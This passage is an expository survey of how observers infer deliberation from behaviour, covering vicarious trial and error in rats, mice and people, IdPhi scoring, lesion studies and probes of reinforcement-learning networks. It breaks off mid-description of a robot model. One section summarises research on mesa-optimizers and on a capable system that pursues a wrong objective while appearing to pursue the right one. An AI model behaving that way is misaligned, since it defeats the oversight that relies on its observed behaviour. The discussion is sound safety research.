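# Behavioural signs that an AI agent is deliberating before it acts

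## What deliberation is and what an observer can see of it

An agent deliberates if, before it acts, it represents the possible outcomes of two or more actions and chooses between the actions by comparing those outcomes. The agent can be anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a rat, a person, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists have looked for outward signs of deliberation in rats since at least the 1940s. AI researchers now look for such signs in trained neural networks, whose internal activity they can record in full but often cannot interpret.

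Suppose two agents come to a junction and both turn left. One worked out where each path leads and preferred what lay on the left. The other has turned left here a hundred times and did so again out of habit. An observer sees the same left turn in both cases. In *Before the Choice*, a paper on how to study what language models represent before they answer, Sion (2026) lists another possible cause, a local rule such as keeping to the left-hand wall.

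### Holding a plan and searching among plans

The word "planning" has caused trouble because it covers several of these cases. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (a box-pushing puzzle), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier researchers had credited this kind of network with planning without saying precisely what they meant. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which is a process that generates several whole or partial plans, predicts how each would turn out, and selects the one with the highest value.

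A driver following a memorised route has a plan but does not search. A network might also hold a single plan and repeatedly replace bad parts of it by rule of thumb, without ever having two plans to compare.

Deliberation differs slightly from planning because it requires comparing alternatives. A rat in a maze that compares food in the left arm with an empty right arm is deliberating, although a single turn is hardly a plan. Searching among plans that begin with different actions is an elaborate form of deliberation. Holding a plan is not enough, since the agent may never have represented an alternative.

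Usage still varies. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This definition is much closer to search than to merely having a plan.

### Working out a choice and looking it up

Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* uses a maze small enough to solve by hand to illustrate the two main ways of choosing. From the starting junction A, a left turn leads to junction B and a right turn to junction C. The two arms at B hold rewards of 5 and 0, and the two at C hold 0 and 1.

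A model-based agent knows which turn leads where and what each place is currently worth, and it works out its choice from those two pieces of knowledge. The general rule, leaving out a factor that discounts delayed rewards, is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in place s, R(s) is the reward in that place, and P(s,a,s′) is the probability that the action leads to place s′. In this maze every turn has one certain result and the junctions hold no reward, so a turn is worth the highest value available at the place it leads to. Turning left at A is worth 5, the larger of 5 and 0, and turning right is worth 1, the larger of 0 and 1, so the agent turns left.

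A model-free agent has no map. It stores only the two finished numbers, or just the instruction to turn left at A, and it learns these from experience. When it finds the reward of 5, it raises the stored value of the turn that led there from B. The next time it reaches B from A, the reward it expects is higher than the stored value of "left at A". It uses this difference, called the prediction error, to raise that value. After enough runs the value approaches 5 and the agent turns left, without ever having traced a path in advance. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes this as using memory in place of computation, which means the agent needs little computation when it chooses but is slow to adjust.

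That slowness gives experimenters a test. Suppose the rich arm holds a different food from the other arm, and the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats that food, usually by injecting lithium chloride, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments. The rat then returns to the maze, which now has no food in it, so the rat cannot learn anything new from eating. A model-based rat replaces the 5 with 0, compares 0 with 1, and turns right on the first run. A model-free rat still has 5 stored for left and 1 for right, so it turns left. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. They call behaviour that passes the test goal-directed and behaviour that fails it habitual. Blocking a path or opening a shortcut instead tests the agent's knowledge of which turn leads where.

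The distinction is less clear than in the maze example. Daw points out that an agent can search once, store the answer and reuse it. It will then fail a devaluation test even though it deliberated earlier. An agent can also search a couple of turns ahead and rely on stored values beyond that. Real animals seem to mix the methods. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (Hasz and Redish, 2018) fitted learning rules to 26,481 laps by seven rats and found that a blend of model-based and model-free choice explained the data better than either did alone.

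In AI papers, "model-free" usually means that engineers built and trained a network without giving it an explicit model of its world. Such a network does not necessarily choose by stored values. Bush and colleagues studied an agent of this type to find out whether it had learned to plan anyway, and Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, explored implicit planning by model-free agents in more open-ended environments.

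### Looking inside

When the agent is a neural network, researchers can study its internal activity as well as its behaviour. They train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to read specific information from that activity, such as the direction in which the agent will next cross a given square. A probe may succeed only because the information was already in the input, so Bush and colleagues also trained matching probes on the raw observation and checked that these did much worse.

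Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. One probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained predicted their network's future movements fairly well, scoring 72 on a 100-point accuracy measure, but editing the activity it read changed the network's action in the intended way only about 7 percent of the time.

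An intervention can also change the agent's situation, as devaluation does. This is the only kind available to someone without access to the agent's internals, but it has a weakness when the agent has learned from human writing. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) notes that text about habits describes the pattern such tests look for, so an agent might reproduce the pattern by extrapolating from its input. Silencing part of the network avoids this problem because it changes the mechanism but not the input, though it works only where researchers can distinguish the habit component from the goal-directed one.

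### The candidate signs

| Outward sign | What the observer records | Agents that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Time spent still at a choice point | Animals, people, robots, and programs whose environment lets them wait |
| Looking between options | Turns towards one option and then another | Agents with a head, a camera or a movable viewpoint |
| Redundant movement | Loops back to the same state that do not advance the task | Agents that move through a world that allows detours |
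| Length of written reasoning | Amount of text before an answer or action | Language models that write before they act |
| Hedging and backtracking | Expressions of doubt and abandoned approaches in that text | Language models that write before they act |
| Flexible choice | A suitable change of behaviour as soon as the task changes | Any agent, if someone changes the task |

Rats pause and look around at the same time, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports similar behaviour in people, who paused longer, rotated farther and changed their direction of rotation when facing difficult offers. The behaviour need not be limited to living things, and *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* studies it with a robot in a T-shaped maze. But a puzzle-playing network can't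 turn to look at its options, because it receives the whole board at every step. At most it can waste moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network sometimes paced in circles.

In language models, the signs of deliberation appear in the text. Bush and colleagues mention the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained mainly by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding good results. Text gives an observer more information than a pause does, but it can also be more misleading. Sion notes that a model may report that an alternative path existed without having simulated it during the decision.

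Flexible choice differs somewhat from the other entries in the table. An agent can show it without ever pausing, but an observer who only watches may wait a long time for the task to change in a way that would reveal it.

### When timing carries no information

Hasz and Redish expect deliberation to be slower than a stored response because simulating consequences takes time, so it makes sense to time a rat at a junction. This reasoning fails for many neural networks. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and in most designs it involves a fixed amount of computation whatever the input. Two networks of the same size would therefore take equally long to produce "left" at the junction, even if only one of them compared the two routes. That network might make the comparison in its middle layers, while the other retrieves a stored response early on and uses its remaining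 layers to carry the response to the output. A delay in a deployed system may mean only that the server was busy.

An agent whose network does a fixed amount of computation per run can get more computation by running it more times. This helps most if something carries over between runs, as in a recurrent network, which keeps its internal activity from one step to the next and so can continue unfinished work. The puzzle-playing network of Taufeeque and colleagues applies three layers three times at every step, so each step performs nine layers of computation in sequence, however hard the position is. An extra step adds another nine. Experimenters can add steps by showing the agent the same observation again without carrying out its actions, which Taufeeque and colleagues call thinking steps. An agent acting on its own could get the same extra steps by pacing back and forth.

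A language model produces one token, a word or piece of a word, per forward pass, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can build on its earlier work. A model that writes 500 tokens before answering runs 500 more passes than if it had answered immediately. The length of that text is therefore the closest thing a language model has to a pause. It shows how much computation the model had available, but very little about how the model used it. The text could be filler, or a justification for an option the model had settled on in the first few passes.

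### Search that nobody designed

Much of the interest in these questions comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training a network is a search of this kind through the network's possible settings. They worry that training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and that its objective may differ from the one the programmers specified.

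In one toy example, every door in a maze is red during training, so an agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that searches for red things will navigate just as competently, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

Why would training produce search at all? One argument is about brevity. The turn-by-turn solution to a long maze takes many instructions, while a general method for solving mazes takes few, so a training process that favours simple solutions may favour the method. Another is about variety. Let P be the total optimization effort that training can spend, and let x be the effort the finished network spends on each situation it meets. Equipping the network to do this costs training f(x). If there are N situations, each needing its own policy, the effort that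 goes into each one is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to divide what is left of its budget among all N situations, whereas the network can spend all of x on the situation it is in. Suppose P = 1000 and f(x) = 100x. With 10 situations, a network that does no searching gets 100 units of effort in each, and one with x = 10 gets only 10. With 1000 situations, the figures are 1 and 10, so the network that searches gets more effort in each.

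Hubinger and colleagues present this as a sketch that rests on questionable simplifications. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a network to pursue a coherent goal. Search is also not harmful in itself. The agent looking for doors searches as much as the one looking for red things, so even after a perfect detector of deliberation had identified the systems whose objectives need checking, someone would still have to check those objectives.

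It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a system is an optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure, so good results do not establish that a system is one. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The paper's most worrying case is a capable system that has the wrong objective but has learned to behave as if it had the right one.

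Researchers disagree about how much an outside observer can recover. Some take pausing and looking back and forth as evidence of deliberation, because animals do it while they are still learning what to choose and do it less as the choice becomes routine. Others answer that the same movements can occur without any weighing of outcomes. In experiments relevant to this possibility, such as those in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012), researchers damage the hippocampus, a brain region that supports spatial memory, and count the head movements that remain. Still others, including Sion, argue that choices alone cannot reveal how an agent made them, since a good enough habit can look just like a plan. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* takes its title from this ambiguity. Someone could accept Sion's claim and still think that an observer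 can learn something from a pause or a well-chosen change to the task.

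## The case that pausing and looking back and forth shows deliberation

Some researchers take seriously the idea that a rat is making up its mind when it stops at a junction and looks down one arm and then the other. They rely mainly on timing, because the appearance of deliberation proves little by itself. Rats do this at some stages of learning and over some choices but not others, and the pattern is roughly what one would expect if they were weighing outcomes.

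### What Muenzinger and Tolman saw

Evelyn Gentry wrote a master's thesis on the behaviour in 1930, and she and the psychologist Karl Muenzinger named it vicarious trial and error (VTE). Miles (2023) explains in *Hippocampal and prefrontal regulation of flexible decision updating during memory-guided learning* that the name reflects a theory. In ordinary trial and error, a rat enters an arm and finds out what is there. Gentry and Muenzinger proposed that a hesitating rat instead imagines the trials and compares the expected results before it moves. They found that VTE was more common while rats were learning, and that more efficient learners tended to do more of it.

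Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, had held similar ideas since 1926. He linked hesitation at a choice point to conscious awareness, by which he meant that the animal represents the results of an act and that these results can become "determiners for or against the act which leads to them". Apart from the reference to consciousness, this is close to the modern definition of deliberation.

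Many psychologists of the time thought a rat learned by strengthening connections between stimuli and movements. On their view, a rat that looks left and then right simply meets one stimulus after another until one sets off a movement. Tolman replied, in Miles's summary, that the amount of VTE could change even when the stimuli did not. If a rat looks back and forth often at a junction one week and rarely at the same junction the next, something in the rat must have changed.

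The best-known example of this behaviour rising and falling comes from Tolman's experiments, in which rats learned to tell two doors apart. A rat stood on a platform facing, for example, a white door and a black one. Food lay behind one colour, and the experimenter swapped the doors at random, so always jumping to the same side did not work. The rats began looking back and forth at about the time their choices started to improve, or slightly before, and did it less once they had learned. Johnson, Varberg and colleagues (2012), in *The hippocampus and exploration*, describe three phases: no looking back and forth at first, a lot of it as performance improves, and none once performance has reached its ceiling.

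If VTE were only a symptom of confusion, it should be most common on the first day, when a rat knows least. But a rat that has learned nothing about the doors has no outcomes to compare, because, as Miles points out, an animal can represent the result of an action only after it has learned some connection between the two.

Tolman's rats did more VTE when choosing white over black than white over grey, whereas people hesitate more when two things are hard to tell apart. Tolman argued that an experimenter tells a person what to look for, while a rat has to discover that brightness matters and side does not. He thought that a strong contrast makes this discovery easier, and that VTE accompanies the discovery. He and a colleague then taught six rats to choose between an easy pair of doors, followed by two harder pairs, and kept testing them on each pair long after they had mastered it. The rats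 did the most VTE on the easy pair early on, but did more on the harder pairs after their performance had levelled off.

This explanation is a little convenient, since it lets VTE rise or fall with difficulty depending on the stage of learning, and six rats is a small sample. The link between VTE and skill was also inconsistent. Quick learners did more VTE in front of the doors, but slower rats did more in a maze experiment at Berkeley. So the amount of VTE doesn't measure how clever or thoughtful a rat is. The theory needs a weaker claim, that VTE marks when a given rat is comparing options.

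A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, gave this claim its modern form in a 2016 review, *Vicarious Trial and Error*. According to Miles, the most popular modern treatment of vicarious trial and error (VTE) regards it as a behavioural marker of deliberation. On this view, a hesitating rat considers its options one at a time.

### From head turns to a score

The simplest way to measure VTE is to watch the rat, or a recording of it, and count each time its head turns from one option to the other. This is slow, and two observers may disagree about whether a small movement counts. Miles notes that researchers have still not settled on one method after almost a century of work.

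Many recent experiments use a score called IdPhi, which a computer works out from the animal's path. Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012), in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, calculated it for rats in a T-shaped maze as follows:

1. An overhead camera records the position of the rat's head 60 times a second, from halfway up the stem of the T until the rat reaches a feeder.
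2. The changes in position, dx and dy, give the direction in which the head is moving at each moment. This direction, φ (phi), is the angle whose tangent is dy/dx, and the signs of dx and dy settle which of two opposite directions it is.
3. Subtracting each direction from the next gives the change in direction, dφ. A change from 359 degrees to 1 degree counts as a turn of 2 degrees, not 358.
4. Dropping the signs of these changes and adding them up gives the score for that pass through the junction.

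In symbols,

$$\text{IdPhi} = \sum_t \left|\varphi_{t+1} - \varphi_t\right|$$

The score ignores the direction of each turn because a glance to the left would otherwise cancel a glance to the right. In an invented example, one rat walks up the stem and turns 90 degrees right, which scores 90. Another rat glances 60 degrees left, swings 120 degrees right, returns 60 degrees to face forward, and then turns 90 degrees right. It scores 60 + 120 + 60 + 90 = 330, although both rats end up facing the same way.

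Some rats weave about more than others, so Papale and colleagues converted each score into a z-score, which measures how far it lies from that session's average:

$$z = \frac{\text{IdPhi} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose both passes come from one session with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 70.

| Invented pass | Turns, in degrees | IdPhi | z-score | Logarithm (base 10) |
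|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain turn | 90 right | 90 | −0.43 | 1.95 |
| Two glances, then a turn | 60 left, 120 right, 60 left, 90 right | 330 | 3.0 | 2.52 |

A z-score calculated within a session compares each lap with the rat's other laps in that session, so it can show which laps had more vicarious trial and error (VTE) but not which rats or sessions did. If a rat hesitated equally on every lap, every lap would score about average.

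The logarithm also reduces the influence of extremely tangled passes, which are few but can dominate an average because most passes are smooth. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios become equal distances, so a pass that scored 1,210 would lie as far above 330 as 330 lies above 90. When Hasz and Redish took logarithms of their rats' scores, they found two separate peaks, one for laps without VTE and one for laps with it. This mildly supports the theory, because it suggests that VTE is a distinct kind of pass and not just the extreme end of ordinary walking.

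Papale and colleagues report that their score agreed well with hand-scored VTE and with the time rats spent paused at the junction. But the score measures only movement, so it does not rise while a rat stands still and stares down one arm.

### When rats do it

*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* draws on several decades of experiments to list when rodents pause and look back and forth, a behaviour called vicarious trial and error (VTE). They do it early in learning a maze, when the outcomes differ only slightly, when they start from different places, when the rules for reward change, and when the evidence conflicts. They stop doing it when a simple procedure is enough, such as always turning left at a certain cue.

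Experienced rats also pause and look back and forth (vicarious trial and error, or VTE) at the start of a day's session. Hasz and Redish compared each early lap with the laps after the fiftieth and found more VTE on eight of the first ten, but no difference for laps 10 to 50. This is consistent with Tolman's rats, which showed no VTE at first, if VTE depends on having something to compare. A well-trained rat already knows how the maze works and needs to learn only that day's details. VTE at the first junction also declined as the rats repeated a choice, while VTE at the second increased only after something unexpected happened. The original paper's abstract reversed the trend at the first junction, and Hasz and Redish (2018) corrected the error in *Corrigendum*.

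Behaviour early in a session is hard to interpret because the rat may also be more alert, hungrier or still exploring. Papale and colleagues designed a task that separates some of these possibilities. One arm of their maze always gave one food pellet after one second. The other gave three pellets after a longer wait, which started at 1 to 30 seconds. Each visit to the three-pellet arm made the next wait there a second longer, and each visit to the one-pellet arm made it a second shorter, so the rat could adjust the wait by choosing between the arms. If the wait started at 20 seconds and the rat would accept 8, it had to visit the one-pellet arm 12 more times than the three-pellet arm. It could then hold the wait steady by alternating between them.

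The rats did roughly this. Whatever the starting wait, they tended to adjust it to between 3 and 9 seconds (7.4 on average), and then alternated for the rest of the session. In 273 sessions from 11 rats, Papale and colleagues found a lot of VTE on laps where a rat repeated its previous choice, which changed the wait, and little on laps where it alternated. Whether the rat repeated or alternated accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in the VTE score, while how far into the session the lap came accounted for less than 10 percent. The scores were highest when a rat broke a long run of alternation with a single repeat.

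These results count against three other explanations:

- **Exploration.** If rats looked around in order to learn the layout, VTE should have dropped sharply once they had found the two rewards. It came back late in the session whenever a rat changed its pattern.
- **Trained orienting.** Perhaps rats learn to turn towards whatever cues have gone with food. But the large reward changed sides between sessions, so the landmarks in the maze did not consistently mark the better arm. Cues also usually lose their pull when the food comes later, whereas VTE increased with the wait. The tone that signalled the wait could not have caused it either, since it sounded only after the rat had left the junction.
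- **A race between two fixed values.** If the brain adds up evidence for each option until one reaches a threshold, close contests should take longest. VTE should then have peaked once the rat had made the two arms about equally attractive, but it was low there.

The last result seems to conflict with the idea that VTE simply tracks difficulty. In an earlier experiment, people choosing between two snacks moved their eyes back and forth more when they liked both about equally. Papale and colleagues suggest that predictability explains the difference. The people could not know which snacks were coming, so they had to compare each new pair. Once a rat had settled on a wait, every lap offered the same options, so it could alternate out of habit without losing anything. On this account, a close choice should produce VTE only if the animal can't know the options in advance.

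### Restaurant Row

A task called Restaurant Row presents offers of this kind. Redish and a colleague first used it with rats. Sweis, Thomas and Redish then ran a new version with 31 mice for 70 days in a row (*Mice learn to avoid regret*, 2018). Each mouse had one hour a day to earn its food on a square track with a feeding site, or "restaurant", at each corner. The four restaurants served chocolate, banana, grape and plain pellets.

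When a mouse reached a restaurant, it entered an offer zone, where the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait for a pellet. The mouse could skip the offer and go on to the next restaurant, or enter a separate wait zone, which started the countdown. It could also quit before the countdown ended, but then it had waited for nothing. Separating the two zones is useful because the mouse makes the first decision, whether to skip or enter, on a separate part of its path.

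For the first week, every offer was one second. The range then widened to 1–5 seconds for five days, 1–15 seconds for the next five, and 1–30 seconds from day 18 on. While food was plentiful, the mice passed through the offer zone faster and along smoother paths, and their IdPhi fell. They still had strong flavour preferences and skipped about half the offers, but they no longer hesitated when choosing.

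The 30-second offers disrupted this routine. At first the mice accepted nearly every offer, then quit during the long waits. Their food intake dropped and took about two weeks to recover, mostly because they ran more laps and quit sooner. Over the same two weeks, their skips became slower and contained more VTE, and this change lasted. Decisions to enter remained fast and smooth. A mouse's path looked the same whether it was entering for a good offer or for a wait it would later abandon.

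From about day 32 to day 70, the mice's food intake, rate of reward and number of laps held steady, but their choices kept changing. They learned to skip the long waits they had once accepted and then abandoned, and by day 70 the longest wait they would accept in the offer zone matched the longest they would sit through. Sweis and colleagues conclude that the mice had moved from choosing first and reconsidering later to deliberating before they chose.

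The layout doesn't seem to explain this. A mouse that heads for the wait zone by default has to turn round to skip, which adds to IdPhi, but the layout was the same in the first 17 days, when the paths were getting smoother. The difference was that the mice now had to compare the flavour with the particular wait when deciding whether to skip. They also took longer and did more VTE when they skipped a flavour they liked, where they had more to give up.

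The timing does not quite fit the theory. VTE on skips had stopped rising by about day 32, before most of the improvement in choices. The mice made more refusals but hesitated about as much over each one, so they do not seem to have deliberated more and more over each refusal.

### The same task for people

*Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* describes two adaptations of Restaurant Row for people at ordinary computers. In Movie Row, players steered round a virtual square track with a screen at each corner. Each screen offered four-second clips of one type, such as kittens, dancing, landscapes or bicycle accidents, after a wait. In the first version, the wait ranged from 3 to 29 seconds. In Candy Row, dispensers beside the computer gave out sweets and snacks. In the later versions, players turned left to accept an offer and right to skip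 it. The researchers analysed the choices of 326 people who had each received at least 40 offers.

To measure how difficult each offer was, the researchers estimated the wait at which each person was equally likely to stay or skip for each type of reward. They counted an offer as hard if it was close to this threshold and easy if it was far from it. For a player whose threshold for kittens was 15 seconds, a 4-second wait would be an easy choice and a 14-second wait a hard one. The researchers calculated the threshold for each offer from all the player's other offers of that type, so that the choice they were trying to explain didn't affect it.

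They then took logarithms and z-scores of most of their measures, much as the rat researchers do. As offers approached the threshold, people paused and turned more, took longer to decide, and travelled farther within the offer zone. Rats and mice also do most VTE near their thresholds in Restaurant Row, so the prediction about close but unpredictable offers holds in three species.

Part of the time in the offer zone was travel. Players could enter on the left or right of the virtual hallway, and crossing its full width took about 1.25 seconds, a large share of a typical decision time of 2.7 seconds. Two versions of the task excluded travel time by holding the player at a gate and measuring the delay between the offer and the first movement. That delay was also longer for hard offers, which travel time cannot explain.

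People also hesitated more when they chose against their own thresholds, accepting a wait they would usually refuse or refusing one they would usually accept. They were slowest when they skipped an offer after accepting the previous one.

The effect of difficulty on decision time was stronger in men than in women. The researchers suggest that experience with video games, which they had not asked about, may be the reason. If so, the sign depends partly on how comfortable the agent is with its controls. In their abstract, the researchers call VTE an index of deliberation in humans, but in the discussion they say only that it may be a correlate shared with rodents.

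Santos-Pata and Verschure (2018), in *Human Vicarious Trial and Error Is Predictive of Spatial Navigation Performance*, also found supporting evidence in people. Head-scanning in a virtual maze was more common early in learning, especially at an early junction where a mistake had serious consequences.

### From timing to deliberation

Put together, the argument of Redish and the researchers who share this view runs like this:

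1. Working out the consequences of each option takes longer than using a stored choice.
2. An animal therefore does it mainly when its stored choices do not settle the matter, because it has not yet formed them, because the rewards have changed, or because the offer is close and unpredictable.
3. VTE increases in those conditions and fades when they pass, in the same animal at the same place.
4. The obvious alternatives predict a different pattern.

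So VTE is evidence that the animal is deliberating.

The strongest part of the case is the claim that VTE comes and goes in this way, which is based on behaviour alone. Several tasks with rats, mice and people support it. Even the undamaged rats in the experiment by Bett and colleagues showed this pattern, doing more VTE before they had found the food than on later runs to the same place.

The claim about when an animal should deliberate comes from theory. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent that can choose by habit or by deliberation. In a simulated T-maze, the agent moved from deliberation to habit, as real rats seem to. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it can't show that rats work the same way.

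Some of the experiments support the conclusion more strongly than others. Sweis and colleagues treat the link between VTE and deliberation as already established by earlier brain recordings, and use it to infer that their mice had begun to deliberate. Their results fit the theory well, but their study partly applies the theory rather than testing it. Papale and colleagues provide a better test because they set out predictions from rival theories and checked them against the same laps.

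Even that test doesn't rule out explanations other than deliberation. The rats did most VTE when they stopped alternating, the mice when they turned down offers they had been used to accepting, and the people when they skipped after accepting. In all three cases the agent was departing from what it had been doing. Deliberation would explain this, since an animal may leave a routine because it has compared its options and found the routine worse. But an animal could also hesitate at these moments because two urges to move conflict, without considering any outcomes.

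Suppose, using invented figures, that rats do VTE on 60 of every 100 laps on which they deliberate and on 10 of every 100 on which they follow a habit. Seeing VTE on a given lap then multiplies the odds of deliberation by six. Seeing none multiplies them by 40/90, a little under a half, so a smooth pass is weak evidence of habit. Miles also says that an animal may deliberate without any VTE. Nobody can get the real figures from VTE alone, because that would require an independent way of telling which laps involved deliberation.

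Behaviour can show that a rat takes longer, moves its head more, and does so when a comparison would be useful, but neural data are needed to show whether the rat represents the food on the left and then the food on the right. Papale (2015), in *Hippocampal Representations on the Spatial Delay Discounting Task*, describes the pattern of vicarious trial and error (VTE) as consistent with deliberation and the activity in the hippocampus as support for that interpretation. Recordings have shown that when a rat pauses, its hippocampal activity can represent positions ahead of it along the paths it might take. How closely that activity follows the rat's goals is still under study, and the Redish Lab published a paper on the question in 2026.

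## The case that the same behaviour can occur without deliberation

A rat could move its head from side to side at a junction for ordinary reasons, without comparing two courses of action. People can make similar movements without having to compare options. A person about to cross a road looks left and right to check for cars, and a learner driver weaves because they correct the steering too late and too hard.

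One possible cause is a conflict between learned responses. Suppose a rat has learned both to return to the place where it last ate and to turn towards a patch of rough floor. If these responses now point in opposite directions, its head may swing between the two directions until one response prevails, without the rat representing what lies at the end of either arm. Or the rat may simply be looking down each arm for information, such as which door is white today. It may also steer unsteadily in a maze it has not yet practised. Or it may not have hesitated at all, and the scoring method may have misclassified a wide turn as vicarious trial and error (VTE).

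Conflict, looking and clumsy steering would all tend to peak early in learning and fade later, much as deliberation would. We therefore need more detail than the rise and fall of vicarious trial and error (VTE) to tell which of them explains it.

### Rats with a damaged hippocampus

If VTE is the outward sign of a simulation in the hippocampus, rats with a damaged hippocampus should do less of it, or do it at the wrong times. In 1995 Hu and Amsel reported a temporary drop in such rats, but they had made the damage with an electric current, which may also have harmed neighbouring tissue. Bett and colleagues used ibotenic acid, a more selective poison. They tested six rats with this damage and five controls that had surgery without the acid. On average, the damaged rats had lost 82 percent of the cells in the upper part of the hippocampus and 38 percent in the lower part.

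Their maze forked twice, so four paths led from a start box to four goal boxes. Every box held chocolate cereal, but in three of them it lay out of reach under a metal grate. The rat had to find the one open bowl by trying boxes, and then had nine more runs before the experimenters moved the reachable food. All the rats had learned these rules before surgery. After surgery, the experimenters removed the last stretch of each path, so that a rat had to jump a 14-centimetre gap to reach a box and a wrong choice took more effort. They counted a VTE whenever a rat faced one alley and then turned its head to face the other.

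The damaged rats made worse choices than the controls, both before and after they had found the food. But over 16 sessions they made about as many VTEs per run as the controls (p = 0.88, so chance alone could easily produce the small difference). The controls made more VTEs only in the first session.

The groups seemed to differ in when they hesitated. The controls did more VTE before they had found the food in each block than after, while the damaged rats showed no significant difference. People usually cite this result, but it is weaker than it sounds. Bett and colleagues tested each group separately, with p just under 0.05 for five controls and about 0.14 for six damaged rats. They don't report testing whether the before-and-after difference was larger in the controls. The damaged rats may have had a smaller difference in the same direction, which a sample of six was too small to detect.

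Two other timing patterns persisted after the damage. In both groups, rats did less VTE over the remaining runs of the block once they had found the food, and more VTE on runs that ended in an error than on the runs just before and after.

The same rats then learned a second task, in which two doorways had curtains of different colours, black and white. Only one of the colours ever led to food, and the experimenters swapped the curtains several times in each session of 12 runs. The damage made no detectable difference to accuracy or VTE in this task. VTE started high in both groups and had fallen low by the eighth session. When the experimenters opened a third doorway, which had a grey curtain and never led to food, the rats made more mistakes and turned their heads more, although the old rule still worked.

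Looking without deliberating explains the curtain results fairly well. A rat that knows the food is behind the white curtain still has to find that curtain, and a third curtain is one more thing to look at. Deliberation could also explain the results if a change in the room makes a rat unsure of the old rule. Bett and colleagues suggest that VTE may mark new learning situations, which fits either account.

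Bett and colleagues also give reasons not to rely too heavily on the contrast between the tasks. The rats learned the maze before surgery and the curtains after it, the maze had gaps to jump and the curtain boxes did not, and some of the hippocampus remained. The experiment shows that rats can do VTE without an intact hippocampus, but it doesn't show whether the rats with hippocampal damage were deliberating. They still chose better than chance, and may have compared options with the remaining tissue or other parts of the brain. Bett and colleagues allow that animals may do VTE for several reasons, only some of which involve deliberating about places.

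### The reply from timing

A defender of the deliberation account can answer that the sign of deliberation is when VTEs occur, not how many there are. *Aging impairs deliberation and behavioral flexibility in inter-temporal choice* interprets the lesion results as showing that the damage left VTE in place but disrupted its link to flexible choice. In its own experiment, young rats late in a session did more VTE on laps that changed the wait for the larger reward than on laps where they alternated between the arms. Old rats did not show this difference, though they did plenty of VTE early on. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* cites two further experiments in which rats did more VTE when they had to rely on knowing a place than when they could repeat a particular response.

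The reply is somewhat convincing. A symptom with many possible causes can still be informative if one of them produces it at distinctive times. For example, a cough that starts every spring suggests hay fever, even though coughs have many causes.

But a later experiment makes it harder to tie this pattern of VTE to the hippocampus. In *Hippocampus, delay discounting, and vicarious trial-and-error* (2015), Bett, Murdoch and colleagues gave rats with hippocampal damage and control rats a task with an adjustable wait. Both groups did more VTE on trials that adjusted the wait. Papale and colleagues had based much of their case for deliberation on this difference between trials. The damaged rats later did badly in a water maze, a standard test of spatial memory, which shows that the lesions were effective.

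The result also does not fit well with the finding that old rats had lost a link that the damaged rats kept. Age impairs the prefrontal cortex as well as the hippocampus, so hippocampal decline may not be why the old rats lost it.

Someone who treats vicarious trial and error (VTE) as a sign of deliberation can still claim that well-timed VTE requires deliberation somewhere in the brain. This claim is hard to test in rats, because nobody can list everything a rat's brain is doing, but easier to test in a machine whose every connection is known.

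### A robot that turns back and forth

Tolman himself tried to predict VTE with an imaginary creature he called the schematic sowbug. Endo and Arkin (2001), in *Implementing Tolman's schematic sowbug*, describe it as steering by two vectors, one for orientation and one for progression, which it computes from its sensor readings. So explaining VTE through the mechanics of steering is nearly as old an idea as the deliberation account.

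*A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* follows a similar path with a simulated wheeled robot in a T-maze. One arm ends in a reward and the other in a punishment, and the reward changes position every five runs. A touch cue at the junction indicates the correct arm. The robot always rolls forward at the same speed, and its network controls only how it turns. The network works like this:

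1. Five groups of units handle touch, vision, distance to the walls, reward and turning. In the full version, every group connects to every other.
2. Each unit has two parts. A "state" part copies the current reading, and a "virtual" part holds the value towards which signals from the other groups push it. The researchers interpret the virtual value as a kind of ideal reading.
3. The connections change by Hebbian learning, which strengthens a link when activity at its two ends coincides. Here a link grows when a signal in one group coincides with a change of signal in the other. Links also fade at a set rate.
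4. Each sensory group sends out the gap between its virtual and state values through these links. The researchers fixed the virtual value for reward at 1, so while the robot has no reward, this group keeps sending out a gap of 1.
5. The signals that reach the turning group combine to set the speeds of the two wheels.

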